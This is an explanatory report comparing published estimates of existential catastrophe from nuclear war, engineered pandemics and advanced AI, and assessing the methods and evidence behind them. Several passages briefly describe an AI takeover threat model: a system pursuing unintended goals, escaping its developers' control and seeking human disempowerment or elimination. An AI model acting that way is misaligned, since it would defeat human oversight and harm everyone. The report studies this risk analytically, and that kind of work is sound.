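# Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI: how likely is each to cause an existential catastrophe, and how good is the evidence?

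## What exactly is being estimated?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions could cause one, but many researchers worry more about dangers that people create, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One reason is that humans and their ancestors have survived natural hazards for a very long time. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation based on the survival of the genus *Homo* that puts the chance of extinction by natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. There is no such record for the human-made dangers, since the atomic bomb dates from 1945 and engineered pathogens and capable AI are newer. Analysts who estimate the probability of these dangers therefore work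 from much weaker evidence, and they often estimate the probability of different outcomes.

The dangers themselves are different kinds of event. A nuclear war starts with a decision, or a mistake, by a government that already owns the weapons. There were about 12,500 warheads in 2023, nearly nine in ten of them American or Russian. The fighting might last hours, though most of the deaths could come later, from famine, if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun for years. An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people have modified or created, which someone releases on purpose or which escapes from a laboratory. After that it spreads by itself, and a small group might be able to start one. An AI catastrophe is harder to picture as a single event. In the scenario that leads most directly to extinction, developers build a system that plans better than people do, the system pursues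 goals they did not intend, and they lose control of it. That could happen quickly or over decades, perhaps with no particular day on which anyone could say it had happened. (People could also use AI to fight wars or design pathogens, which is a different route to disaster.)

### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early and influential definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), is that an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence matters more in this definition than the number of dead. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, as a horror that humanity could endure, because it could eventually recover. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), uses a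 similar definition in a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, where existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's whole potential.

Hilary Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only a premature end can be a catastrophe. It would also count *Homo sapiens* evolving into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, which would not be a catastrophe. The definition is too narrow because it excludes outcomes that look about as bad as extinction. For example, a nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology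 to take permanent control of the whole world.

A drawback of the broader definition is that nobody could confirm such a catastrophe soon after it happened. Suppose a worldwide dictatorship seizes power with the help of AI. Greaves points out that observers would reasonably call this an existential catastrophe, but if the regime turned out to be short-lived, most of the future's value would not have been lost. One way to avoid this problem is to define the catastrophe by expected value, meaning how far the event lowers what one could reasonably expect of the future. The broader definition also depends on a view about what the future ought to contain. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the complaint that Bostrom's desirable futures draw heavily on transhumanism, the programme of using technology to go beyond human biology, and that most people would not share them.

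Questions about the number of deaths or survivors avoid both problems, so they appeal to people who run forecasting surveys. But they don't capture existential catastrophes that people survive. It would be such a catastrophe if an AI system permanently took power and kept eight billion people alive but helpless.

"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) sets the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, according to Baum's (2009) *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on such dangers, sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people today. Covid-19, which Ord thinks may have killed more than 25 million people, counts as a global catastrophe under the first definition, but even the 1918 influenza, which killed between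 1% and 5% of humanity, does not count under the second.

Other surveys use different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute studied whether large language models (the technology behind chatbots) could help people make biological weapons. For that study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about events that reduce the population by 95%. The wording of that question appears beside another Metaculus question, *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one billion people?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.

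| What has to happen | Rough size, for a population of 8.2 billion | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | 0.001% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 10 million deaths | 0.1% of humanity | Bostrom and Ćirković, in Baum |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | over 820 million deaths | 2022 forecasting tournament |
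| Population falls by 95% or more | 410 million survivors at most | Metaculus |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | nearly everyone dead | 2022 forecasting tournament |
| Humanity permanently loses its potential | no number of deaths required | Bostrom, Ord |

The choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of forecaster. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median expert estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts) estimated 9% and 1%. Comparing the experts' 6% for extinction with the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe would make the superforecasters look more pessimistic, though they gave lower probabilities for both outcomes.

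### How likely is the event, and how likely is it to be the end?

A probability of existential catastrophe from a named cause is really two probabilities multiplied together:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(existential catastrophe given the event)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened, and it is easy to overlook. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It deliberately examined only how researchers had estimated the likelihood of each threat, leaving its severity aside. In a reply that he summarises in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum argues that analysts have to study severity as well, because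 they are estimating the probability that some event crosses the line for "existential", wherever they draw it.

Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of nuclear war this century and a 1 in 200 chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe. Another thinks the chance of war is only 5%, but that the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe is 1 in 50. Both put the total risk at 0.1%, but the first has more reason to work on preventing war, and the second has more reason to work on feeding the survivors.

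A nuclear war can be fairly likely and still carry a small risk of extinction, because a catastrophe that wipes out humanity has to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people. That would be by far the worst event in history, but up to 3 billion people would still be alive. Ord says he did not rate the existential risk from nuclear war higher because nobody knows of a scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, or has a solid account of how war would permanently end civilisation. He does, however, expect the arsenals to grow. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but says it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with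 whatever came next.

Both the probability of the event and the conditional probability of catastrophe depend on how the event is defined. The use of a single nuclear weapon in anger is relatively likely but has a tiny chance of leading to existential catastrophe, while a full exchange between the largest arsenals is less likely but more dangerous. Either definition is fine, but multiplying one study's chance of any nuclear use by another study's chance of extinction after a full exchange gives a meaningless number. The problem is worst for AI. If the event is "people build AI more capable than themselves", nearly all the controversy is about the conditional probability. If it is "people permanently lose control of their future to AI", the conditional probability is 1 by definition, and all the controversy is about how likely the event is.

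Forecasters sometimes estimate the conditional probability directly. In August 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave a 10% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more, and a 7% chance for a biological catastrophe. Even a 95% fall would leave around 400 million people, roughly the world's population in the late Middle Ages, so the chance of extinction given a catastrophe should be lower still.

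### Yearly risks and longer ones

Some studies give a risk per year, some a risk by 2100, some a risk over the next hundred years. If an event has the same probability p in every year, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of escaping in any one year is 1 − p, so the chance of escaping n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of not escaping is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A risk of 0.2% a year therefore comes to 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18% over a century. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is close enough, but multiplication fails badly for larger risks. At 2% a year it gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 87%.

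The formula can also be reversed to convert a total risk P over n years into a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The forum post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* applies this to the 2022 tournament, with n = 78 for the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. A 6% risk of extinction by 2100 then converts to about 0.08% a year.

Assuming a constant annual risk is a strong claim about the world. A risk of 0.2% every year gives 18% over a century, but so does a risk of 2% a year for ten years followed by none. The risk over the coming decade is 2% in the first case and 18% in the second. For AI, an uneven pattern seems at least as plausible as a constant one, since much of the danger may cluster around the years in which developers first build very capable systems. Nuclear risk presumably rises in a crisis and falls afterwards. Beard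 and colleagues generally interpret estimates as based on "business as usual", with people working to reduce the danger about as hard as they do now. They suspect that this overstates future risk, though economic development could also make the world more fragile.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk over a century. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.4% has an average estimate of 0.2% for the coming year. Her estimate for the century is 16.5%, rather than the 18% that a constant 0.2% a year would give, because each year of survival makes a yearly risk of zero more likely.

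### Frequency and degree of belief

A statement such as "the chance is 3%" can report an observed frequency, meaning that the event happened 3 times in 100 over a long run of similar cases. Insurers and public health researchers use probabilities of this kind. The statement can also express a degree of belief, meaning that the speaker is about as confident of the event as of drawing the single black ball from a bag of 33. This reading, usually called Bayesian, can apply to something that has never happened. Someone using it starts with a prior, the probability they held before looking at the evidence, and adjusts it by a fixed rule (Bayes' theorem) as evidence comes in.

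Any probability of human extinction must be at least partly a degree of belief. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Such a belief need not be arbitrary, since its holder can give reasons that others can challenge. But when evidence is thin, a person's estimate depends mostly on their prior, the probability they assigned before seeing it. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that some danger is serious, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. A piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is serious as if it isn't would move them to 67% and 2%, still far apart. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, which researchers on ordinary risks can usually find, would move them to 99.9% and 91%, close enough to agreement for most purposes.

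### Where the figures come from

**Historical records** are the most familiar source. An analyst counts past events and divides by the years observed to get a base rate. For an event too extreme to have happened yet, the analyst can extrapolate from smaller ones by assuming a mathematical rule for how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. Researchers have done this for deaths from biological attacks with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x deaths falls in proportion to x^(−a). If a is 0.5, an attack that kills more than a billion people is a thousand times rarer than one that kills more than a thousand, but if a is 1, it is a million times rarer. A short record of small attacks is hardly enough to determine which value is right. Beard and colleagues rate such extrapolation low for rigour.

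**Models** represent a mechanism, such as how smoke cools the climate, how an infection spreads, or how combinations of failures could start a war. They are especially useful for estimating the conditional probability, because they trace what follows once the event has begun. Beard and colleagues rate studies that adapt large scientific models well as highly rigorous. Such studies are also the hardest to carry out, and because modellers seldom design for the end of civilisation, the outcomes that matter here are at the limit of what the models can handle.

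With **chains of argument**, an analyst breaks the catastrophe into steps, gives each a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Readers can then see which step they dispute. But modest disagreements compound quickly. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give less than 5%. Actual estimates can differ far more. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of a possible pandemic from influenza research, both of which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it then escapes control. Their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million.

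**Polled judgment** means asking domain experts, superforecasters or the public for their estimates and usually reporting the median. In the 2020 review, 45% of sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. Discussion among the people polled does not always lead to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament, neither the specialists nor the generalists had materially changed the other side's mind.

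A subtler defect of polls is that multiplying the median chance of an event by the median chance that extinction would follow may not give the median overall risk. Suppose three people put the chance of the event at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that extinction would follow at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Their overall risks are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%, but multiplying the two medians gives 25%.

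## What figures have been put on all three dangers together?

Most published estimates cover only one danger. The few sources that cover all three are especially useful because their estimates mostly come from the same people and use the same definition of disaster.

### An Oxford conference in 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey of participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008. The participants gave their best guess at the chance that, before 2100, various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction.

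The median estimate of the chance of a million deaths was 30% for both nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 10% for superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). For a billion deaths, the medians were 10% for nuclear war, 10% for engineered pandemics and 5% for AI. For extinction, AI had the highest median at 5%, followed by engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. Roughly speaking, because AI's median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, the typical respondent saw little chance that AI would kill a billion people without causing extinction, but thought that nine in ten nuclear wars on that scale would leave survivors.

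Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which some people may have meant as zero. If so, the medians are too high. They don't say how many people answered. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophe are presumably more worried about it than most.

The list of dangers is also out of date. Respondents gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as AI and higher than all wars combined (4%). Later lists rarely include them. Researchers may have learned something about nanotechnology, or they may have become interested in other things. Either way, a poll of a small field partly measures which topics its researchers are discussing that year.

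### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures are probably Ord's, from *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His total for all causes was about 1 in 6, which includes another 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers.

Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI rests on a very short argument. He starts from what he takes to be the general view of AI experts, that there is about an even chance of people building AI agents within the century that can outperform humans at almost every task. If that happens, he says, we shouldn't be shocked if those agents inherit our future. His estimate implies that the chance of catastrophe, if such AI is built, is about 1 in 5.

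Ord thinks one should estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by starting from an overall impression and adjusting it as evidence comes in. A sceptic would start with a tiny estimate and raise it only with hard evidence. There was little evidence about AI in 2020, so Ord's 1 in 10 depends largely on his initial impression.

The dataset *xrisk questions*, which collects published estimates, quotes Ord's warning that his figures are neither completely objective nor precise, and are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". If each figure could be three times too high or too low, engineered pandemics might be about as dangerous as AI, but nuclear war would still be much less dangerous than either. Ord's figures also allow for his expectation that people will take these dangers more seriously in future, so his estimate for a world that carried on as before would be higher.

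Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers only catastrophes that nuclear war causes directly. Elsewhere in the book, he guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk over the century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7%, or seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. This figure is higher because a war, or the fear of one, could also push governments to build biological weapons or rush out AI systems that nobody has properly tested. Ord therefore thinks preventing war matters more for humanity's survival than the 1 in 1,000 alone would suggest.

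In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed how each risk had changed. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He saw both good and bad changes for pandemics and AI. Covid-19 had exposed how badly prepared governments were, but scientists had also produced vaccines in record time. Governments had begun to take the danger from AI seriously, but the leading companies had begun to race each other.

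Some critics object more to the whole exercise than to any one number. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers with unusual moral commitments dominates the study of existential risk. They also think that studying hazards separately neglects how vulnerable societies are and how one disaster can lead to another. Ord's own guess about great-power war gives this second criticism some support. A simpler complaint is that readers can't check the figures. Ord explains at length why engineered pandemics worry him, but he gives no calculation that leads to 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

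### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected estimates from 169 people rather than one, and they had to defend their numbers to each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The forum post *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these two numbers.) Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others studied existential risk more generally.

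The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* says the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that both groups could accept. In most categories, the two groups' forecasts didn't converge.

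Forecasting tournaments usually pay participants for accuracy, which isn't possible for forecasts about extinction in 2100. The organisers therefore paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For the distant questions, they paid participants to predict other participants' forecasts. They also rewarded written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Paying people to predict each other's forecasts is an imperfect substitute for rewarding accuracy, because a participant who thinks everybody else is wrong earns more by predicting their mistaken answers.

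The organisers worried that months of discussion about engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so they left them out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey. The engineered pandemic figures therefore didn't go through the same process of argument and revision as the others.

The table gives medians for the survey and the tournament, and Ord's own estimates.

| Source and date | What has to happen, and by when | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI |
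|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | At least 1 million dead, by 2100 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| The same | At least 1 billion dead, by 2100 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| The same | Human extinction, by 2100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, within 100 years | 0.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
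| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8% | 3% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Tournament domain experts, 2022 | The same | 0.55% | 1% | 3% |

### Which danger comes first?

Which danger ranks highest depends on how severe a catastrophe is being considered, at least for some forecasters. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. In the 2008 survey, AI likewise ranked as the least likely of the three to kill a million or a billion people, but the most likely to cause extinction.

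The reason is that the superforecasters' estimates imply a catastrophe is much more likely to lead to extinction if AI causes it. Dividing their chance of extinction by their chance of catastrophe gives about 2% for nuclear war, a little over 1% for an engineered pandemic and 18% for AI. These figures are rough because the estimates are medians, which don't divide exactly. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a nuclear war ends when the combatants run out of warheads or people willing to fire them, and an epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, but an AI system that had killed 800 million people might still be running and pursuing the goal that led it to kill them.

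The domain experts put AI first at both thresholds. They ranked nuclear war second for catastrophe, at 8% against 3% for an engineered pandemic, but ranked an engineered pandemic second for extinction, at 1% against 0.55% for nuclear war. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe again gives 7% for nuclear war, 33% for an engineered pandemic and 25% for AI. The domain experts and superforecasters therefore differ by a factor of about four on whether an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, and by a factor of a hundred on whether one will kill practically everyone. Most of their disagreement about engineered pandemics is about whether one that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill practically everyone else.

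However, the domain experts' rows combine figures from separate groups. AI specialists supplied the AI figures, nuclear specialists the nuclear ones and biologists the ones for pathogens, so none of them ranked all three dangers. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it, so each figure may be too high, and by different amounts. Corsa Online's *Investigadores estiman el riesgo de extinción humana para el año 2100*, a news report on the tournament, also gives extinction figures for experts without that specialist knowledge: 2% for AI, 0.19% for nuclear war and 0.1% for engineered pathogens. These are higher than the superforecasters' figures but in the same order, whereas the specialists' figures put engineered pandemics above nuclear war.

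Ord also ranks the three dangers in the specialists' order, but his figures are much further apart. His figure for nuclear war, 0.1%, is close to the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction and well below the nuclear specialists' 0.55%. But his figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs.

Differences in time horizon and definition explain only part of the gap between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters'. The time horizon matters little. Ord's estimates cover 100 years and the tournament's cover 78, but at a constant yearly risk his 10% for AI only falls to 7.9% over 78 years. Ord also counts disasters that people survive, which could explain much of the gap for AI and some of the gap for pandemics. But Ord and the superforecasters really do disagree about engineered pandemics. For the definition to explain that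 whole gap, there would have to be 300 permanent collapses for every extinction, and the superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance even to an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

The superforecasters' figures also seem slightly inconsistent. Their median for extinction from all causes was 1%, but their medians for the three dangers add up to less than 0.5%, and natural disasters add almost nothing. Perhaps they expected as much danger from causes nobody asked about as from all the named ones. It may also be that medians of very small guesses don't sum to the median for the total.

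The tournament's AI figures are now four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### RAND and the Lancet Commission

In 2022 Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risk. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, carried out the assessment. It covered nuclear war, severe pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes (RAND, 2024). Its peer reviewers included Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist known for his research on how people judge risk.

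RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. It discussed how much harm each of the three dangers could do, how the risk was changing and how uncertain the evidence was, but it didn't give extinction probabilities comparable to Ord's. That may well be the right approach for an agency that plans for emergencies, but it doesn't settle which of the three is most likely to end humanity.

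The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a 35-member panel convened by the medical journal, presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. It named 17 threats, ranging from nuclear conflict to obesity and low educational attainment. It said two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, have "extinction potential" this century.

That phrase describes how much harm a threat could do, not how likely the harm is. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission measured each threat in disability-adjusted life-years, a standard public health unit equal to one lost year of healthy life. For each threat, it took the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario from 2025 to 2100, counting only losses that policy could prevent. It put threats that could cause human extinction by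 2100 in a separate top tier, however unlikely that outcome was, above threats that could each cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years. The journal's editorial, which Common Dreams quotes, calls the likelihood of both dangers "low", which could mean anything from the superforecasters' 0.074% to the AI specialists' 3%.

The Commission's estimates of harm don't measure extinction either. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet*, the Commission calculated that preventing malicious AI would save 10.4 billion healthy years, while obesity could take away 23.1 billion. Spread over everyone alive, 10.4 billion years is about fifteen months each. In an extinction, the average person would lose decades. So the estimate must either give extinction a small weight because it is unlikely, or describe something much less bad.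 A reader who compared the two totals would think obesity is more than twice as serious as AI, and would miss why the Commission put AI in the top tier.

For nuclear war, the same newspaper reports an estimate of about 133 million immediate deaths, which is less than 2% of humanity, so any case for extinction has to rest on the famine that would follow. The Commission says that this famine "would affect all regions of the world". There is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show that the famine would kill everyone. The Commission also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which are relevant to how likely a war is but not to whether anyone would survive it.

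The AI category covers more than its name suggests. Common Dreams quotes a passage in which the final route to disaster is loss of control over AI systems that seek "human disempowerment or elimination". The people who built such systems might have had no malicious intent.

Engineered pandemics, however, have no entry of their own on the Commission's list. The list in Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning* includes naturally occurring pandemics, but mentions biological weapons only as something AI might help people make. HotNews.ro's *Omenirea riscă să dispară în următorii 75 de ani* quotes the Commission's report to the same effect. In CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview before the launch, the Commission's co-chair said it was too early to include mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Readers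 therefore can't use the list to compare engineered pandemics with nuclear war or AI.

Some of the press coverage gave probabilities for AI, though CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* says only that the Commission found "wide divergence" among forecasters. Pplware's *Guerra nuclear e inteligência artificial podem levar a humanidade à extinção*, a Portuguese report, prints a table in which superforecasters give a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.4% chance of extinction, while AI experts give 12% and 3%. Those are the 2022 tournament's medians, with the superforecasters' 0.38% rounded up. Pplware presents them as part of the wider debate and doesn't say that the Commission adopted them as its own. The forecasters settled on those numbers by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

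## How likely is a nuclear war?

No two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, though at least two have had them for the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Only the United States has used them in war, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), those bombings may tell us little about the present, partly because Japan didn't know such weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have made it surrender.

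### What 77 quiet years can show

If the chance of a nuclear exchange were a constant 3.8% a year, the chance of 77 years in a row without one would be 0.962^77, or 5%. With any higher constant risk, it would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3.8% a 95% upper bound on the yearly risk. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, gives almost the same answer, 3.9%.

The record of 77 years without a nuclear war gives only an upper bound on the yearly risk, which could be much lower. A yearly risk of 1% would produce such a record 46% of the time, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would do so 93% of the time. Someone who initially thought those two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 2 to 1.

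To get a single estimate, an analyst has to add a prior. Laplace's rule treats every yearly risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. After s events in n years it gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/79, or 1.3% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when little is known, puts more weight on values close to 0 or 1. It gives (s + ½)/(n + 1), or 0.6% a year, which is about half the Laplace estimate from the same data.

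Both priors also imply that in 1949 the chance of war within a year was 50%, which hardly anyone would have believed. Someone might instead have started at 1 in 1,000 and held that estimate as firmly as if she had seen one war in a thousand years. Her estimate would now be 1 in 1,077.

| Starting assumption | Yearly chance after 77 quiet years | Chance over the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.3% | 56% |
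| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year, firmly held | 0.09% | 8.5% |

(The last column allows for the fact that each further quiet year would lower the estimate.)

Nor is the risk really the same every year. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reckons that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he studied, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. But if nearly all the danger comes in crises, most of the 77 years hardly tested anything, and the record amounts to a few dangerous episodes that ended well. (Survivorship is a further complication, since nobody would be left to study the record of a world that a war had emptied.)

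### Counting near misses

With no wars to count, analysts look at the times when one nearly started. The calculation is simple:

yearly chance of war = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a war

The Lancet Commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, an average of one every three years. If each had a 0.1% chance of becoming a war, the yearly risk was 0.03%. If the chance was 1%, the yearly risk was 0.3%, and if it was 10%, the yearly risk was 3%. This hundredfold range comes entirely from the assumed chance of escalation, which the count of close calls doesn't measure.

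The outcomes of the 21 incidents don't narrow that range much. If each had a 10% chance of escalating, the chance of none escalating would be 11%, which is unlikely but plausible. At 1% per incident it would be 81%, and at 0.1% it would be 98%. Laplace's rule gives a 1/23 chance that an incident escalates, and hence a yearly risk of 1.4%, almost the same as it gave for the years without a nuclear war. Knowing that there were 21 near misses therefore adds almost nothing unless someone can judge how close each one came to war.

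Historians and participants disagree badly about that, even for the best-documented case. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and imposed a naval blockade. President Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war at somewhere between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and Douglas Dillon, who sat on the same crisis committee, recalled that its members saw no real risk of one. Hellman counts one crisis of this severity in 66 years. On Kennedy's odds, crises like it would contribute a risk of 0.5% to 0.8% a year, but on Bundy's they would contribute 0.015%. (Kennedy was talking about war in general, which may explain some of the difference.)

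None of these men knew everything that mattered. Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an American invasion, which Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured. Soviet submarines near the blockade line carried nuclear torpedoes, and American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force them to the surface. According to a crew member on one submarine, the captain thought a world war might have begun and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer calmed him down. This account didn't become public until 2002. Hellman thinks that, if it is accurate, 25% is a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that the crew would have fired the torpedo.

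Two later incidents were false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. In January 1995 Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached the national leadership. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, consider the 1995 alarm more serious than the better-known 1983 one, because it is the only one they know of in which a leader explicitly considered launching in response. But relations between Moscow and Washington were far worse in 1983, so a leader who had received Petrov's alarm might have been more likely to believe it.

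More generally, people disagree about whether such cases show that the system is dangerous or that it works. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* argues that the world has been lucky, and that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. A believer in deterrence could reply that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down because they feared a nuclear war, and that armies put people between the sensors and the missiles so that someone can question an alarm. This reply seems stronger for the leaders in 1962 than for the submarine, where a great deal depended on which officers happened to be aboard.

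The list of incidents has problems too. Andrew Bennett, who has examined what case studies can contribute, notes that secrecy leaves any public list biased and incomplete. He argues that a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies can't produce precise estimates. A longer list also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. A compiler with looser standards might find 60 incidents where the Commission found 21, but the extra ones would mostly be milder, and the average chance of escalation should fall accordingly.

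### Breaking a war into steps

Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown before one has ever happened by working out which smaller failures would have to combine to cause it and estimating how often each occurs. Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in 2008. His *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) describes a model that covers only war over Cuba and has four steps: something happens that could start a crisis, it does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into a full-scale war.

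*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on the work, gives most of the inputs. Hellman counted three potential triggers in about fifty years, or 6% a year. One of them, the 1961 deployment of American missiles to Turkey, had led to a major crisis, so he gave each trigger a 33% chance of doing so. He then gave a major crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% risk of nuclear use a year. After the fourth step, his estimate for full-scale war was 0.02% to 0.5% a year, which he called a lower bound because he had left out every other way a war might start.

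The inputs are less certain than they look. The 33% is based on one case out of three. In his later chapter, Hellman gives his 2008 range for the chance that a crisis goes nuclear as 1% to 50%, and that change alone would lower the bottom of the range for nuclear use tenfold.

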